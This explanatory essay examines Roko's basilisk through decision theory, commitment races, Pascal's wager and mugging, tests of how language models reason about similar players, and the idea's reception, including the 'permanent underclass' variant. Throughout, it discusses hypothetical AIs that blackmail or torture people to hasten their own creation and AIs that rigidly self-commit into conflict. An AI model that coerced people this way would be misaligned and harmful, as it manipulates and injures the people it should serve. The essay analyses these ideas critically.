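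It is also hard to tell a threat from an offer, because the difference depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Bob will give Alice a gift worth 50 only if she helped to build him, and she loses 20 by helping. She ends up with 30 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't. If she had expected nothing from Bob, this is a generous offer. If she had expected him to give everybody the same gift unconditionally, she is 20 worse off than expected if she helps and 50 worse off if she doesn't, which are her payoffs in the blackmail game. On either view, helping is worth 30 more to her than not helping.

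One natural baseline is what Bob would do if he ignored how his policy affects people's behavior. If he is benevolent and would have liked to give everyone the gift, his policy is a threat, because withholding the gift means giving up something he values. His policy is an offer if the gift is expensive and he would otherwise have kept it.

Roko's case is easier to classify as a threat, because a benevolent AI would have no reason to torture people except to influence them, and the torture leaves them worse off than if the AI had ignored them or had never existed. Yudkowsky calls an agent that pressures its victim by threatening to do the opposite of what the victim wants a "utility function inverter." He thinks sane agents should strongly oppose this tactic, because nobody should want to live in a world where it is a normal part of negotiation. The baseline used for comparison matters more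 when an AI or a company merely withholds its benefits from people who did not help.

### Commitment races

If Alice can protect herself by committing to refuse, Bob can try to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves, however those threats came about. Whoever commits first can then gain a lot from whoever commits later. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. If both drivers do this at once, they crash.

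Who moves "first" here depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it decides, not on the calendar. A coward gives in to whatever commitments it has learned about by then. Although Alice lives long before Bob, he moves first if she studies his program before deciding how to respond to threats. She moves first if she has already resolved to refuse. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's advice, in the same 2010 reply, not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive.

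Kokotajlo is mainly worried about AIs that commit too early and clash. He imagines two AIs that each modify themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, a different mathematical rule for dividing gains. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands outrageous, and their commitments force them into war. Both would do better to think longer before committing, but each fears the other will commit first.

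Kokotajlo argues that an AI could make a commitment binding just by altering its own code, which people cannot do, so the fact that people rarely make devastating threats may not mean that AIs won't. When he first learned about updatelessness (sticking to the policy that looked best before you learned anything that might change your mind), he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

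DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains why refusing demands, or accepting only fair ones, may not make the other side back down. Such a policy works if the other agent studies it and chooses the best response. But an agent following the policy refuses to adapt to the other agent's policy, because adapting would make it exploitable, and the other agent may refuse to adapt for the same reason. Two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are playing Chicken, each choosing without knowing what the other will do. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

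*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an agent could resist this kind of influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on a weaker claim, that the proposal could stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster.

A superintelligence would have the advantage over a person in a race to commit first, because it could bind itself and the person could not. A human promise never to give in is therefore worth less than Alice's. But the AI can't use this advantage on somebody who is unable to see what it has committed to, and people are very bad at working out what a machine that doesn't exist would commit to.

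Nobody has proved that refusing blackmail is always the best policy, or that logical decision theories always recommend it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they do not know whether functional decision theory is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally. They claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what agents do and not on how they decide. They have no precise definition of fairness either. Applying their theory also requires specifying which facts depend on the output of an agent's reasoning, and they have no general method for working this out. What Alice and Bob should do depends mostly on this. She should refuse if his program depends on her policy, but he should threaten if her policy depends on his program.

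### How language models answer Newcomb-like questions

Roko assumed that a future AI would reason acausally. Researchers have begun testing how existing language models handle problems involving this kind of reasoning, but the tests described here concern cooperation and attitudes to decision theory, not blackmail across time.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, and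 it never cooperated at the highest scores.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was selfish. As the similarity score rose, the argument that players who think alike will choose alike appeared more often, while the total welfare of both players rarely came up. Gemini and Claude were also easy to influence, since they responded even to similarity scores that were random noise.

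These results offer little support for the basilisk. The six models cooperated with players they considered similar to themselves and defected when the similarity was low. A person alive today would presumably be very unlike a superintelligence, so a superintelligence that behaved like these models would presumably defect. In Yudkowsky's comparison, defecting means letting people fear the AI and then leaving them alone.

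Earlier in 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 and found that more capable models tended to favor evidential decision theory more. Kundu and colleagues quote this finding and credit Oesterheld and colleagues with first establishing the trend in 2025. But an AI that followed evidential decision theory and already knew Alice had refused would have no more reason to punish her than one that followed causal decision theory.

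Emery Cooper looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not consistently give the evidential answer. Sixteen were confounded. One, for example, asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent that acts more in line with causal decision theory. Opus answered "no," which counts as a causal answer, but a model could give that answer without preferring causal decision theory. Of the 17 remaining questions, Cooper judged that 13 had the same right answer under evidential and functional decision theory, so they could not show which of these theories the model was closer to. Only two depended on whether an agent should stick to its earlier policy after learning new facts, as Bob would have to do to punish Alice.

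## Tiny probabilities and rival threats

Doubts about the AI's motives make the punishment seem less likely, but they don't rule it out. If the punishment is terrible enough, a donation might seem worthwhile to avoid any chance of it, even one in a billion.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century French mathematician, argued for belief in God in a similar way. He thought reason could not settle whether God exists, so he asked which bet was better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* reconstructs the argument from three premises. The first is that if God exists, people who wager for him gain an infinite reward, while every other outcome has a finite value. The second is that a rational person gives God's existence some probability above zero, and the third is that a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Any positive probability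 multiplied by infinity is infinite, so wagering for God has the higher expected utility however unlikely he is to exist.

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* compares the basilisk to a futurist version of Pascal's wager. Both are arguments for making a limited sacrifice now because of an extreme outcome later. The basilisk relies on a punishment instead of the reward in Pascal's usual version, but the arithmetic is much the same.

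Pascal's infinite reward creates a difficulty that the basilisk can avoid. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin is as good a bet as wagering outright. Going out for a hamburger is as good a bet too, if there is some chance that you will end up a believer anyway. The basilisk avoids this if its punishment is finite, because halving the chance of a trillion days of punishment halves the expected loss. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that a large finite reward would work for Pascal too, as long as it is large enough for the most doubtful person in his audience who still gives God some chance of existing.

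More importantly, believing in God does not make God more likely to exist, whereas the AI will exist only if people build it. A donor who pays to escape punishment makes the AI slightly more likely, which increases the risk to everyone who doesn't pay. Suppose a donation raises the AI's probability by a thousandth of its current value, and the AI would punish 5,000 other people as harshly as it would have punished the donor. The donation then adds five times as much total risk for others as it removes for the donor. A selfish donor might still pay, but the altruists Roko was writing for should not.

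*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* points out that Pascal's wager also differs in being meant for everyone. Someone who spreads the wager can believe they are doing their listeners a favor, while spreading Roko's argument exposes listeners to the threat.

### The expected-value sum

Let c be what you lose by helping and H the harm a punisher would inflict. Let p be the probability of an AI that punishes you if you didn't help, and q the probability of one that punishes you if you did. Helping has an expected loss of c + qH, and not helping has an expected loss of pH. Helping is therefore the better choice only if (p − q)H > c.

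Suppose that c is 20, H is a trillion and p is one in a billion.

| Value of q | Expected loss if you help | Expected loss if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,020 | 1,000 |
| 2 in a billion | 2,020 | 1,000 |

If q is zero, you should help. If q equals p, the two threats cancel out, so you may as well keep your 20. If q is two in a billion, you should refuse to help, even if someone offers you 900 to do it.

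With these figures, helping is worthwhile only if p exceeds q by more than 2 in 100 billion. A worse punishment makes the required gap smaller, but p must still exceed q. When H is very large, the answer depends almost entirely on which of these two tiny probabilities is larger.

### Rival punishers

Philosophers call this problem the many-gods objection. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam could reason this way just as well as Pascal. J. L. Mackie later added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more gods by imagining, for every real number, a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master," who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

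Ben Roth's short story *Roko's Wager* (Sci Phi Journal, 2022) has a counterpart to the perverse master. Engineers who have heard of the basilisk build it out of fear, but the AI finds its existence a burden and punishes its makers. Outside fiction, the blogger Ziz LaSota came to fear that hostile AIs would torture people for trying to save the world.

Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others. Jeff Jordan dismisses invented gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. They say a perfect being is a simpler hypothesis than a god with a favorite number.

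Duncan agrees in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that the probabilities matter. He imagines an urn with a million balls, all black except one, which is white. A ticket that wins if you draw a black ball is clearly better than one that wins if you draw the white ball, however large the prize. A skeptic who says that a god who rewards skeptics *might* exist therefore also has to show that this god is no less likely than the Christian one.

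Duncan thinks the skeptic can do this. Scripture offers weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. But if a god gives people too little evidence, it seems less unjust for him to reward those who withhold belief than those who believe anyway. Duncan considers both gods extremely improbable and doubts that anyone can tell whether one is 0.001% more likely than the other. He concludes that the wager has no definite answer.

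The basilisk has no scripture or tradition behind it, but its defenders could appeal to simplicity. An AI with almost any goal could start pursuing that goal earlier if people built the AI earlier. A threat to punish everyone who helped would be self-defeating, because if it worked, the AI making the threat would never exist. An AI that punishes all its makers therefore needs a strange motive, like the misery in Roth's story. If these were the only two kinds of punisher, p would probably be larger than q.

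But other kinds of AI could also have reason to punish donors, because "helping" is not a single act. A donor who gives to one project may be holding back another. If the other project succeeds first, its AI would have the same reason to punish that donor as Roko's singleton has to punish people who gave too little. A benevolent AI might also want to deter people from rushing, since a catastrophe could prevent it from ever existing. Neither motive is stranger than the one Roko proposed. To know whether a donation lowers your risk, you would have to know which project will succeed and what conduct its AI will want to encourage. Nobody can estimate this to within 2 in 100 billion, so the reply that protects Pascal's wager from the objection about invented gods does not work for the basilisk.

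### Pascal's mugging

If someone still insists that p is a little larger than q, the question is whether a tiny difference in probability should decide what a person does when the stakes are enormous. Yudkowsky raised this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, his mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer in *Pascal's mugging*. His mugger has no gun, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. On average, Pascal would receive 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over his wallet. Objections to infinite utility don't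 give him a reason to refuse, because all the quantities are finite.

*Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that changing the mugging from a threat to an offer matters because a policy of refusing blackmail works only against threats. A person who has resolved never to give in to Roko's AI could still be won over by an AI that promised an enormous reward.

One solution is to limit utility, so that no outcome can be worse than some fixed amount. With p at one in a billion and c at 20, any limit below 20 billion makes helping a bad bet, even if q is zero. The drawback is that additional harm hardly counts near the limit. This is hard to accept for deaths, because doubling the number of victims would make almost no difference. It is easier to accept for one person's own suffering, which is what the basilisk threatens.

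Another proposal, defended by the philosopher Nicholas Smith, is that a rational person may treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a million, someone who puts the basilisk at one in a billion could ignore it, but the readers Roko had in mind, who put it at 1%, could not. Hájek and Jackson describe a case that counts against the proposal. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives and will release it in return for your wallet, but only if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Handing it over seems reasonable even though snow is extremely unlikely. Another problem is that a serious risk can be divided into parts that each fall below the threshold. The chance that a mugger will knock you out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but stepping back is still sensible.

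The third approach is to lower the probability as the claimed stakes rise. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Pascal reasons this way early in Bostrom's dialogue, when he says a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give Pascal a formula. If the mugger promises x days of bliss, Pascal puts the chance of getting them at 1 in 1,000,000 × (x + 1,000). The offer is then never worth more than a millionth of a day of bliss, however large x is.

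Their mugger replies that for every promise of x days, 2<sup>x</sup> of his colleagues are silently making the same promise, so the total now grows without limit. Pascal can respond with a probability that falls even faster, but his only reason for choosing that formula is that it lets him keep his wallet. The basilisk raises a similar difficulty. A computer that could torture someone for a year could presumably go on for a thousand, so a punishment a thousand times longer is not obviously a thousand times less likely.

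Hiller and Hasan prefer to look for "many muggers" rather than adjust utilities or probabilities. The mugger points Pascal to one remote possibility, that he will get quadrillions of happy days if he pays. Pascal has overlooked another that seems equally likely, that somebody will give him the same reward *because* he refused. The two possibilities cancel out, so Pascal keeps his wallet. This goes further than Duncan, who would say only that Pascal can't tell which is more likely.

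They add that asking for the wallet is evidence against the mugger's claimed powers, because someone who had them would hardly need 10 livres. This argument doesn't work against the basilisk, since an AI that does not yet exist does depend on other people's money. The cancellation argument still applies to the basilisk as long as people have no better evidence for one punisher than for its rivals.

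Philosophers have not settled how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. "Fanaticism" is the view that any finite good, even if guaranteed, is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good, however small that chance is, as long as it is above zero. A fanatic would give up saving 1,000 lives for certain to get a one-in-10,000 chance of saving enough others. Hájek and Jackson report that many people find this absurd, but that rejecting it leads to paradoxes of its own. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either extreme caution about risk or circular preferences. Rival threats are therefore a better answer to the basilisk than a general rule about tiny probabilities, because they work even for a fanatic.

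### Whether a copy's pain is yours

If H is measured in days of misery, a trillion units is about 2.7 billion years, while an 80-year life lasts about 29,000 days. At odds of one in a billion, an AI that could punish people only during a natural lifetime would pose an expected loss far below one day. To reach a trillion, it would have to keep its victims alive for vastly longer or torture simulated copies of them.

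The copies matter to a selfish person only if harm to a copy is harm to the original. People who think that a person consists of memories and character may accept this, because a perfect copy has both. But an AI could make two copies, which would then lead separate lives, and they cannot both be the same person as the original. People who think that survival requires the same living brain regard any copy as somebody else. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* goes further and denies that even someone's future self is the same person. It treats selfish concern for that future self as psychologically necessary, but not selfish concern for a copy.

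A commenter on the same post, Owlmirror, raises a different problem. Roko's AI wants to be built sooner because people die while they wait for it. If it can make accurate copies of the dead, it can bring them back, so it has much less reason to hurry. If it can't, the person it tortures isn't you. An AI might escape this dilemma if it could copy only people who had left detailed records or preserved their brains. But anyone who thinks a tortured copy of you is really you should think the same of a rescued copy.

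The argument still works despite doubts about copies if H has no limit. For someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that a copy's pain is their own, the expected loss falls from 1,000 to 10, which is less than what they would lose by helping. An AI that tortured the copy for a hundred times as long would bring the expected loss back to 1,000.

If the copy is somebody else, its suffering is still bad, but the threat becomes a kind of hostage-taking. Another commenter pointed out that the AI would do better to threaten his family and friends, whom he cares about more than any copy.

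The premise is unnecessary if you might already be the copy. If an AI runs 999 simulations of you at the moment you decide, and you can't tell them from the original, the chance that you are one of them is 99.9%. If you are, the punishment would fall on you directly. But you would still need some reason to think such an AI exists and punishes people for refusing to help rather than for helping, so the problem of rival threats remains even if you are in a simulation.

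### The basilisk as implicit religion

An AI that recreates the dead to punish them resembles a god who judges souls. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as an example of "implicit religion," in which a commitment that people regard as secular takes a religious form. She examines its debt to older religious arguments and the expectation that a superintelligence will be a being with its own purposes. She is interested in the contrast with the community where the basilisk appeared, whose members aimed to perfect human reason and often contrasted reason with religion. She told a journalist that this "explicitly secular community is adopting religious categories, narratives and tropes," a remark quoted in Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence*.

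The resemblance does not show that the argument is wrong, and Singler does not claim it does. In an earlier research summary, *dont read this post* (2016), she said she would not debate the argument's logic or validity. She wanted to examine how people on forums such as LessWrong draw a moral boundary between the religious and the secular.

Other writers have extended the religious reading. In *Punished by the Future*, Kwiatkowski calls the basilisk a "vernacular theology" in which people surrender their agency to a future machine. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* goes further than Singler and treats Roko's idea as a literal example of religious belief. This literal reading is hard to reconcile with Roko's wish for people to build a different AI.

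## How the basilisk was received and whether it has moved anyone

### The reply and the ban

Yudkowsky answered Roko in the comments before he deleted the post. He began, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot," then told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He wrote that the post potentially gave such machines "an increased motive to do extremely evil things." He was disheartened that people could be clever enough to think of something dangerous but not clever enough to keep quiet about it.

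Within four hours, he removed the post and all the discussion under it. He left a notice, reproduced in *Roko's basilisk*, saying that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers." He thought the harm justified the deletion even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case." He also banned further comments on the subject.

Roko deleted everything else he had written on LessWrong and left. He returned briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about the ideas that led him to the basilisk. He put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500. By 2020, he was comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager and arguing that the many-gods objection defeats both.

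The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators occasionally swept through old threads, leaving pages full of "comment deleted." Most of what they removed argued against the basilisk, so frightened readers lost the replies that might have calmed them. Some of these readers emailed RationalWiki, and its editors wrote their article partly to help them. One LessWrong user protested by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time a moderator censored a post. The user planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting harmful regulation passed. The threat was ordinary blackmail, and Yudkowsky did not give in.

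In July 2014, Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time." Auerbach wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the basilisk requires, but he didn't say how many. He inferred this mainly from the ban on discussing the basilisk, which was natural because people seldom forbid discussion of an idea they consider merely silly.

### Information hazards

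Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had treated the post as a potential information hazard, information that can do harm when people learn it. Instructions for making nerve gas are an information hazard because a reader might use them against others. Other information harms the person who learns it, such as a description that sets off a panic attack. Roko's argument, if it worked, would harm its readers by making them targets.

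Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about an AI that pursued CEV. He was worried about this whole class of ideas, because someone might fix one so that it worked. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading about them, so he thought even a small chance of harm was reason enough to keep them off his site. He was indignant that Roko had published the argument despite thinking it might work.

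This explanation is consistent with what he wrote in 2010. In his notice, he said only that the issues were "hopefully" false, and in his reply he doubted that anyone foolish enough to dwell on the blackmail would know enough to be in danger. He was evidently uneasy about the general idea, so critics who say it frightened him are partly right, but he wasn't endorsing Roko's scenario.

His claim that the post had no benefit is harder to accept. Roko was warning about a flaw in the goal that SIAI proposed to give its AI, and if he was right, SIAI needed to know. But he was an intern there and could have told SIAI privately, as a security researcher tells a company about a flaw before telling the public.

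Deleting the post also made sense only if fewer people would hear the argument as a result, and instead more did. LessWrong users normally voted down strange extrapolations of the site's ideas and forgot about them. The ban made this one famous through the "Streisand effect," in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake." Bostrom, who has written a typology of information hazards, says the best response is often to carry on as though there were no hazard. We can't judge how often deletion works from one famous failure, though, because successful deletions don't attract attention.

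The basilisk frightened some people, and that fear was a harm whether or not any AI ever punishes anyone. In that limited sense, it was an information hazard for them.

### How many people were afraid

*Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* reports that the thought experiment caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. The anxiety is harder to measure than the uproar, which is well documented.

The best-known report comes from Roko, who wrote that one person at SIAI, whom he did not name, was so worried by the possibility that they had terrible nightmares. Since he mentioned the nightmares in the post itself, the post can't have caused them. Slate wrote that Roko had given nightmares to "several LessWrong users" and brought them to the point of breakdown, and West Coast Stat Views repeated the sentence in 2026. Yudkowsky's notice referred to "some readers," but gave no number and did not mention breakdowns.

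Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and longtime LessWrong user, said only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so confident about who was affected when they didn't know anyone who was.

The best figures come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong readers, which asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no.

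| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| A few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| A day to a week | 80 | 5.3% |
| A month or more | 13 | 0.9% |

More people reported spending time worrying than reported anxiety, so some of them probably counted a minute of uneasy thought as worry. For most people the worry passed quickly, but five respondents said theirs had lasted more than a year.

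Only 75 of 1,469 people (5.1%) said without qualification that Roko's argument was correct. Another 339 said it was correct but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons. Even the 5.1% may be too high, because a few percent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey, and eight of the 75 said elsewhere that they didn't know what the basilisk was.

The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for all LessWrong readers. Anyone distressed enough to leave the community for good would probably have missed the survey. Others may have been embarrassed to admit they were afraid, although only eight people skipped the basilisk questions but continued the survey.

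### What frightened people did

The survey also covered donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly SIAI). People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated, and so were people who had worried about it.

The higher rate of giving is weak evidence that the basilisk moved anyone, because the sums were small. The 75 believers made up 5% of respondents and gave $6,601 in total, about 5% of all reported donations. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10, while Roko's AI demanded all of a donor's disposable income. A simpler explanation for the higher rate is that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to worry about the basilisk and to support an institute that works on AI safety.

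Other reactions did not involve helping an AI. Roko himself tried to leave the subject behind. *Roko's basilisk* mentions LessWrong users who tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives, so that no future AI could reconstruct them and torture the copy. Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, wrote in 2013 that people were "foolish" not to take the idea seriously, but someone who takes the threat seriously also has a reason to oppose building the machine that would carry it out.

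### Ziz LaSota

Ziz LaSota's preoccupation with the basilisk has attracted more attention than anyone else's. In the New York Times article *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, Beam (2025) describes how LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to work at a start-up and give part of her income to charity. She debated the risks of AI online but never worked on them. On long walks with Anna Salamon, the director of a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning, she agonized over whether her efforts to stop AI from going rogue might backfire.

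LaSota wrote on her blog that she came to believe "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This reverses Roko's argument, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for helping too little. Appeasing the hostile AIs would have meant giving up, so her fear was a reason not to work on a safe AI rather than a reason to build one.

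She doesn't seem to have given up. In *The Zizians*, a pseudonymous warning about LaSota and her followers, Mojave reports that she wrote of spending a long time "suffering from Basilisks" and that she seems to have got over it by trying to become one. Mojave also says she supported holding trials, once a superintelligence existed, to punish people for having eaten meat. Mojave is openly hostile to her, so this account of her motives needs some caution.

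Mojave also says the group drew on functional decision theory to argue that nobody should ever surrender, because people who surrender invite others to coerce them. This extends Yudkowsky's policy of refusing blackmail far beyond blackmail. Police officers, for example, will arrest people who resist, whether or not they resist on principle.

Investigators have linked six violent deaths to the group, including those of a landlord in California, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and two of the group's members. LaSota is not charged with any of the killings, and her lawyer in a related case says she is innocent. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported in February 2026 that none of the group's criminal cases had gone to trial.

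Nothing made public so far ties the deaths to the basilisk. Beam writes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from revenge and mental illness. The Nation (2025) identifies one constant in the group's shifting beliefs, a fear that AI could annihilate humanity. Many people who have never heard of Roko share that fear, and it gives little reason to build AI faster.

### Musk and Grimes

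Much of the basilisk's fame comes from a pun. In 2015, the musician Grimes put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood" and said an AI would torture the character forever. Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018 and found that Grimes had used it first. According to The Conversation, he tweeted at her, she replied, and a romance began. Later that year, the publicity for another of her songs included a joke that future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of people who listened to the song.

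Writers sometimes bring up this story when discussing Musk's motives, because he has founded AI companies. The story shows that he had heard of the basilisk and found it funny, but it isn't evidence that he feared it.

### Claims about the people who build AI

Several writers in 2026 have linked the basilisk to the AI industry as a whole. A September column in Defector starts from social media posts by two engineers at the AI company Anthropic. One wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The other put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. The column argues that AI insiders want the public to accept the technology as inevitable, and that the basilisk relies on the same "basic trick" of getting people to stop asking whether to build something and adapt to a future they could still refuse.

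The comparison has some merit, because Roko's donor treats the AI's arrival as settled and people in the industry often talk as if it were. But the engineers wrote about extinction, not about punishment for those who fail to help. An engineer who thinks someone will build the technology anyway might take the job to make it safer, or for the salary, without believing in the basilisk. One of the two engineers had also quit, whereas the basilisk would have frightened him into staying.

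Head Topics' *Basilisco de Roku*, a Spanish-language article from November, calls the basilisk the vision that unites the leaders of AI. But it describes their beliefs as divided, ranging from accelerationism (the view that people should develop technology as fast as possible) to the fear of human extinction. It doesn't quote any of them on the basilisk.

West Coast Stat Views calls people terrified by the basilisk "True Believers," relying partly on a passage by Carl Brown, a software industry commentator. Brown's evidence that the basilisk distressed people is the sentence from Slate about nightmares, and he admits that some of the people he criticizes say they don't believe in any version of it. His more modest point, which is easier to defend, is that people who hear the story may come away imagining an impossibly powerful AI, even if told not to take the torture seriously. That could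 affect public opinion about AI, but it is not evidence about why anyone builds it.

No AI developer appears to have publicly named the basilisk as a reason for building AI. The clearest statement of that motive comes from Gilfoyle, a fictional programmer in the TV series *Silicon Valley*.

Developers' silence is only weak evidence that the argument hasn't moved them, since they might be embarrassed to admit to such a fear. Anyone who believed the argument would also have a reason not to explain it to colleagues, because doing so would expose them to the same threat. The 2016 survey partly avoids this problem because people could answer anonymously. Its respondents were LessWrong readers rather than a sample of AI developers, but they knew the argument better than almost anyone, and the few who accepted it donated no more than their proportional share.

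## The version in which the threat is being left without a share

AI developers rarely talk about a vengeful machine, but some talk openly about ending up poor. The journalist Jasmine Sun described this fear in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, a New York Times essay of April 30, 2026. People who share it think they have little time to build wealth before AI and robots can do all human work. They expect that the rich will then own the machines, and everyone else will live on welfare with no way to move up.

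### The premises

The exclusion version can be set out in six steps:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever I do.
2. Human work will then earn little.
3. Wealth and power will go to whoever holds a stake at that moment.
4. People get stakes mainly by building, funding or working on AI now.
5. So I should do one of these.
6. If many people reason this way, AI arrives sooner.

Premises 1 to 4 are claims about the world, and premise 5 is the advice that follows from them, provided that going without a stake is worse than doing what it takes to get one. Premise 6 plays no part in the individual's reasoning. A person can accept the advice and still regret its effect on everyone else.

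Different writers supply different parts of the argument. On premise 1, Sun quotes the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or let others start it.

For premise 2, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace workers makes factories and data centers more important relative to people, which gives society less reason to care about people. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever a person can. In a note added later, the author complained that many readers had taken the essay to be about inequality between people, when its main concern was humanity's collective position. Buying shares would do little to improve that collective position.

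In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander sets out the reasoning behind premise 3. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, all capital grows at the same rate, so each owner's share of the total stays about the same. People who started with no capital "remain poor forever."

Sun described a strict form of premise 4 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. She said the AI community spreads the belief that people without "literal equity in frontier AI" will lose their economic leverage. Other versions require much less. The Argument, an online magazine, describes a viral post, "The Normie Handbook for Escaping the Permanent Underclass," which told workers to start automating their own tasks with AI. Critics dispute premises 2 to 4, and *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that even shares in Anthropic or OpenAI would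 not save their owners.

### Where the phrase came from

The word "underclass" is decades older than this fear. According to Sun, it caught on in the United States in the 1960s as a name for factory workers whom automation had left behind. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* doubts this history. It quotes Isabel Sawhill, who in 1989 associated the underclass with violent crime, drug abuse, teen pregnancy and joblessness. Sawhill was writing about people who could work but lived on welfare, whereas the AI version describes people willing to work whose labor nobody would need.

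Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?*, which analyzes social media posts, found the phrase "permanent underclass" in scattered older discussions of inequality not particularly connected with AI. During 2025, people in Silicon Valley began to use it for AI's effect on the economy, and an article by Kyle Chayka in the New Yorker brought it to a wider public. Chayka attributed much of the theory to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became an investor. Aschenbrenner does not appear to have used the phrase in public.

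By the middle of 2026, people were using it for many other things. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted it in June in support of a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centers. Others applied it to anyone who had failed to get a cheap mortgage before 2022, and cryptocurrency promoters offered their products as a way to escape.

A lot of this is joking. *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent* describes the phrase as "gallows humor" about missing out on the wealth AI will create. Sun called it "a meme and a hyperbole" when Rory Truex interviewed her for *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, and said she did not want to suggest that most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed in it. She also thinks memes affect what people do. Her essay says most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass.

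Critics call the advice that goes with the joke the "grab the bag" thesis. "Bag" is slang for money, and the thesis is that you should make as much as you can in the last few years when people can still earn it. This is looser than the six premises, because a person could follow the advice by working at a bank. The AI industry attracts people who want to do this partly because of what it pays. *The only Permanent Underclass* contrasts researchers at one of Meta's AI labs, who made $500,000 a year, with those at its newer superintelligence lab, who made more than $25 million.

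A similar argument circulates in China with less emphasis on owning shares. Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China* quotes a Chinese analysis of her essay that sorts the country's articles on AI into those that emphasize how powerful AI is and urge readers to learn it quickly, and those that emphasize how terrifying it is and urge them to get on board quickly.

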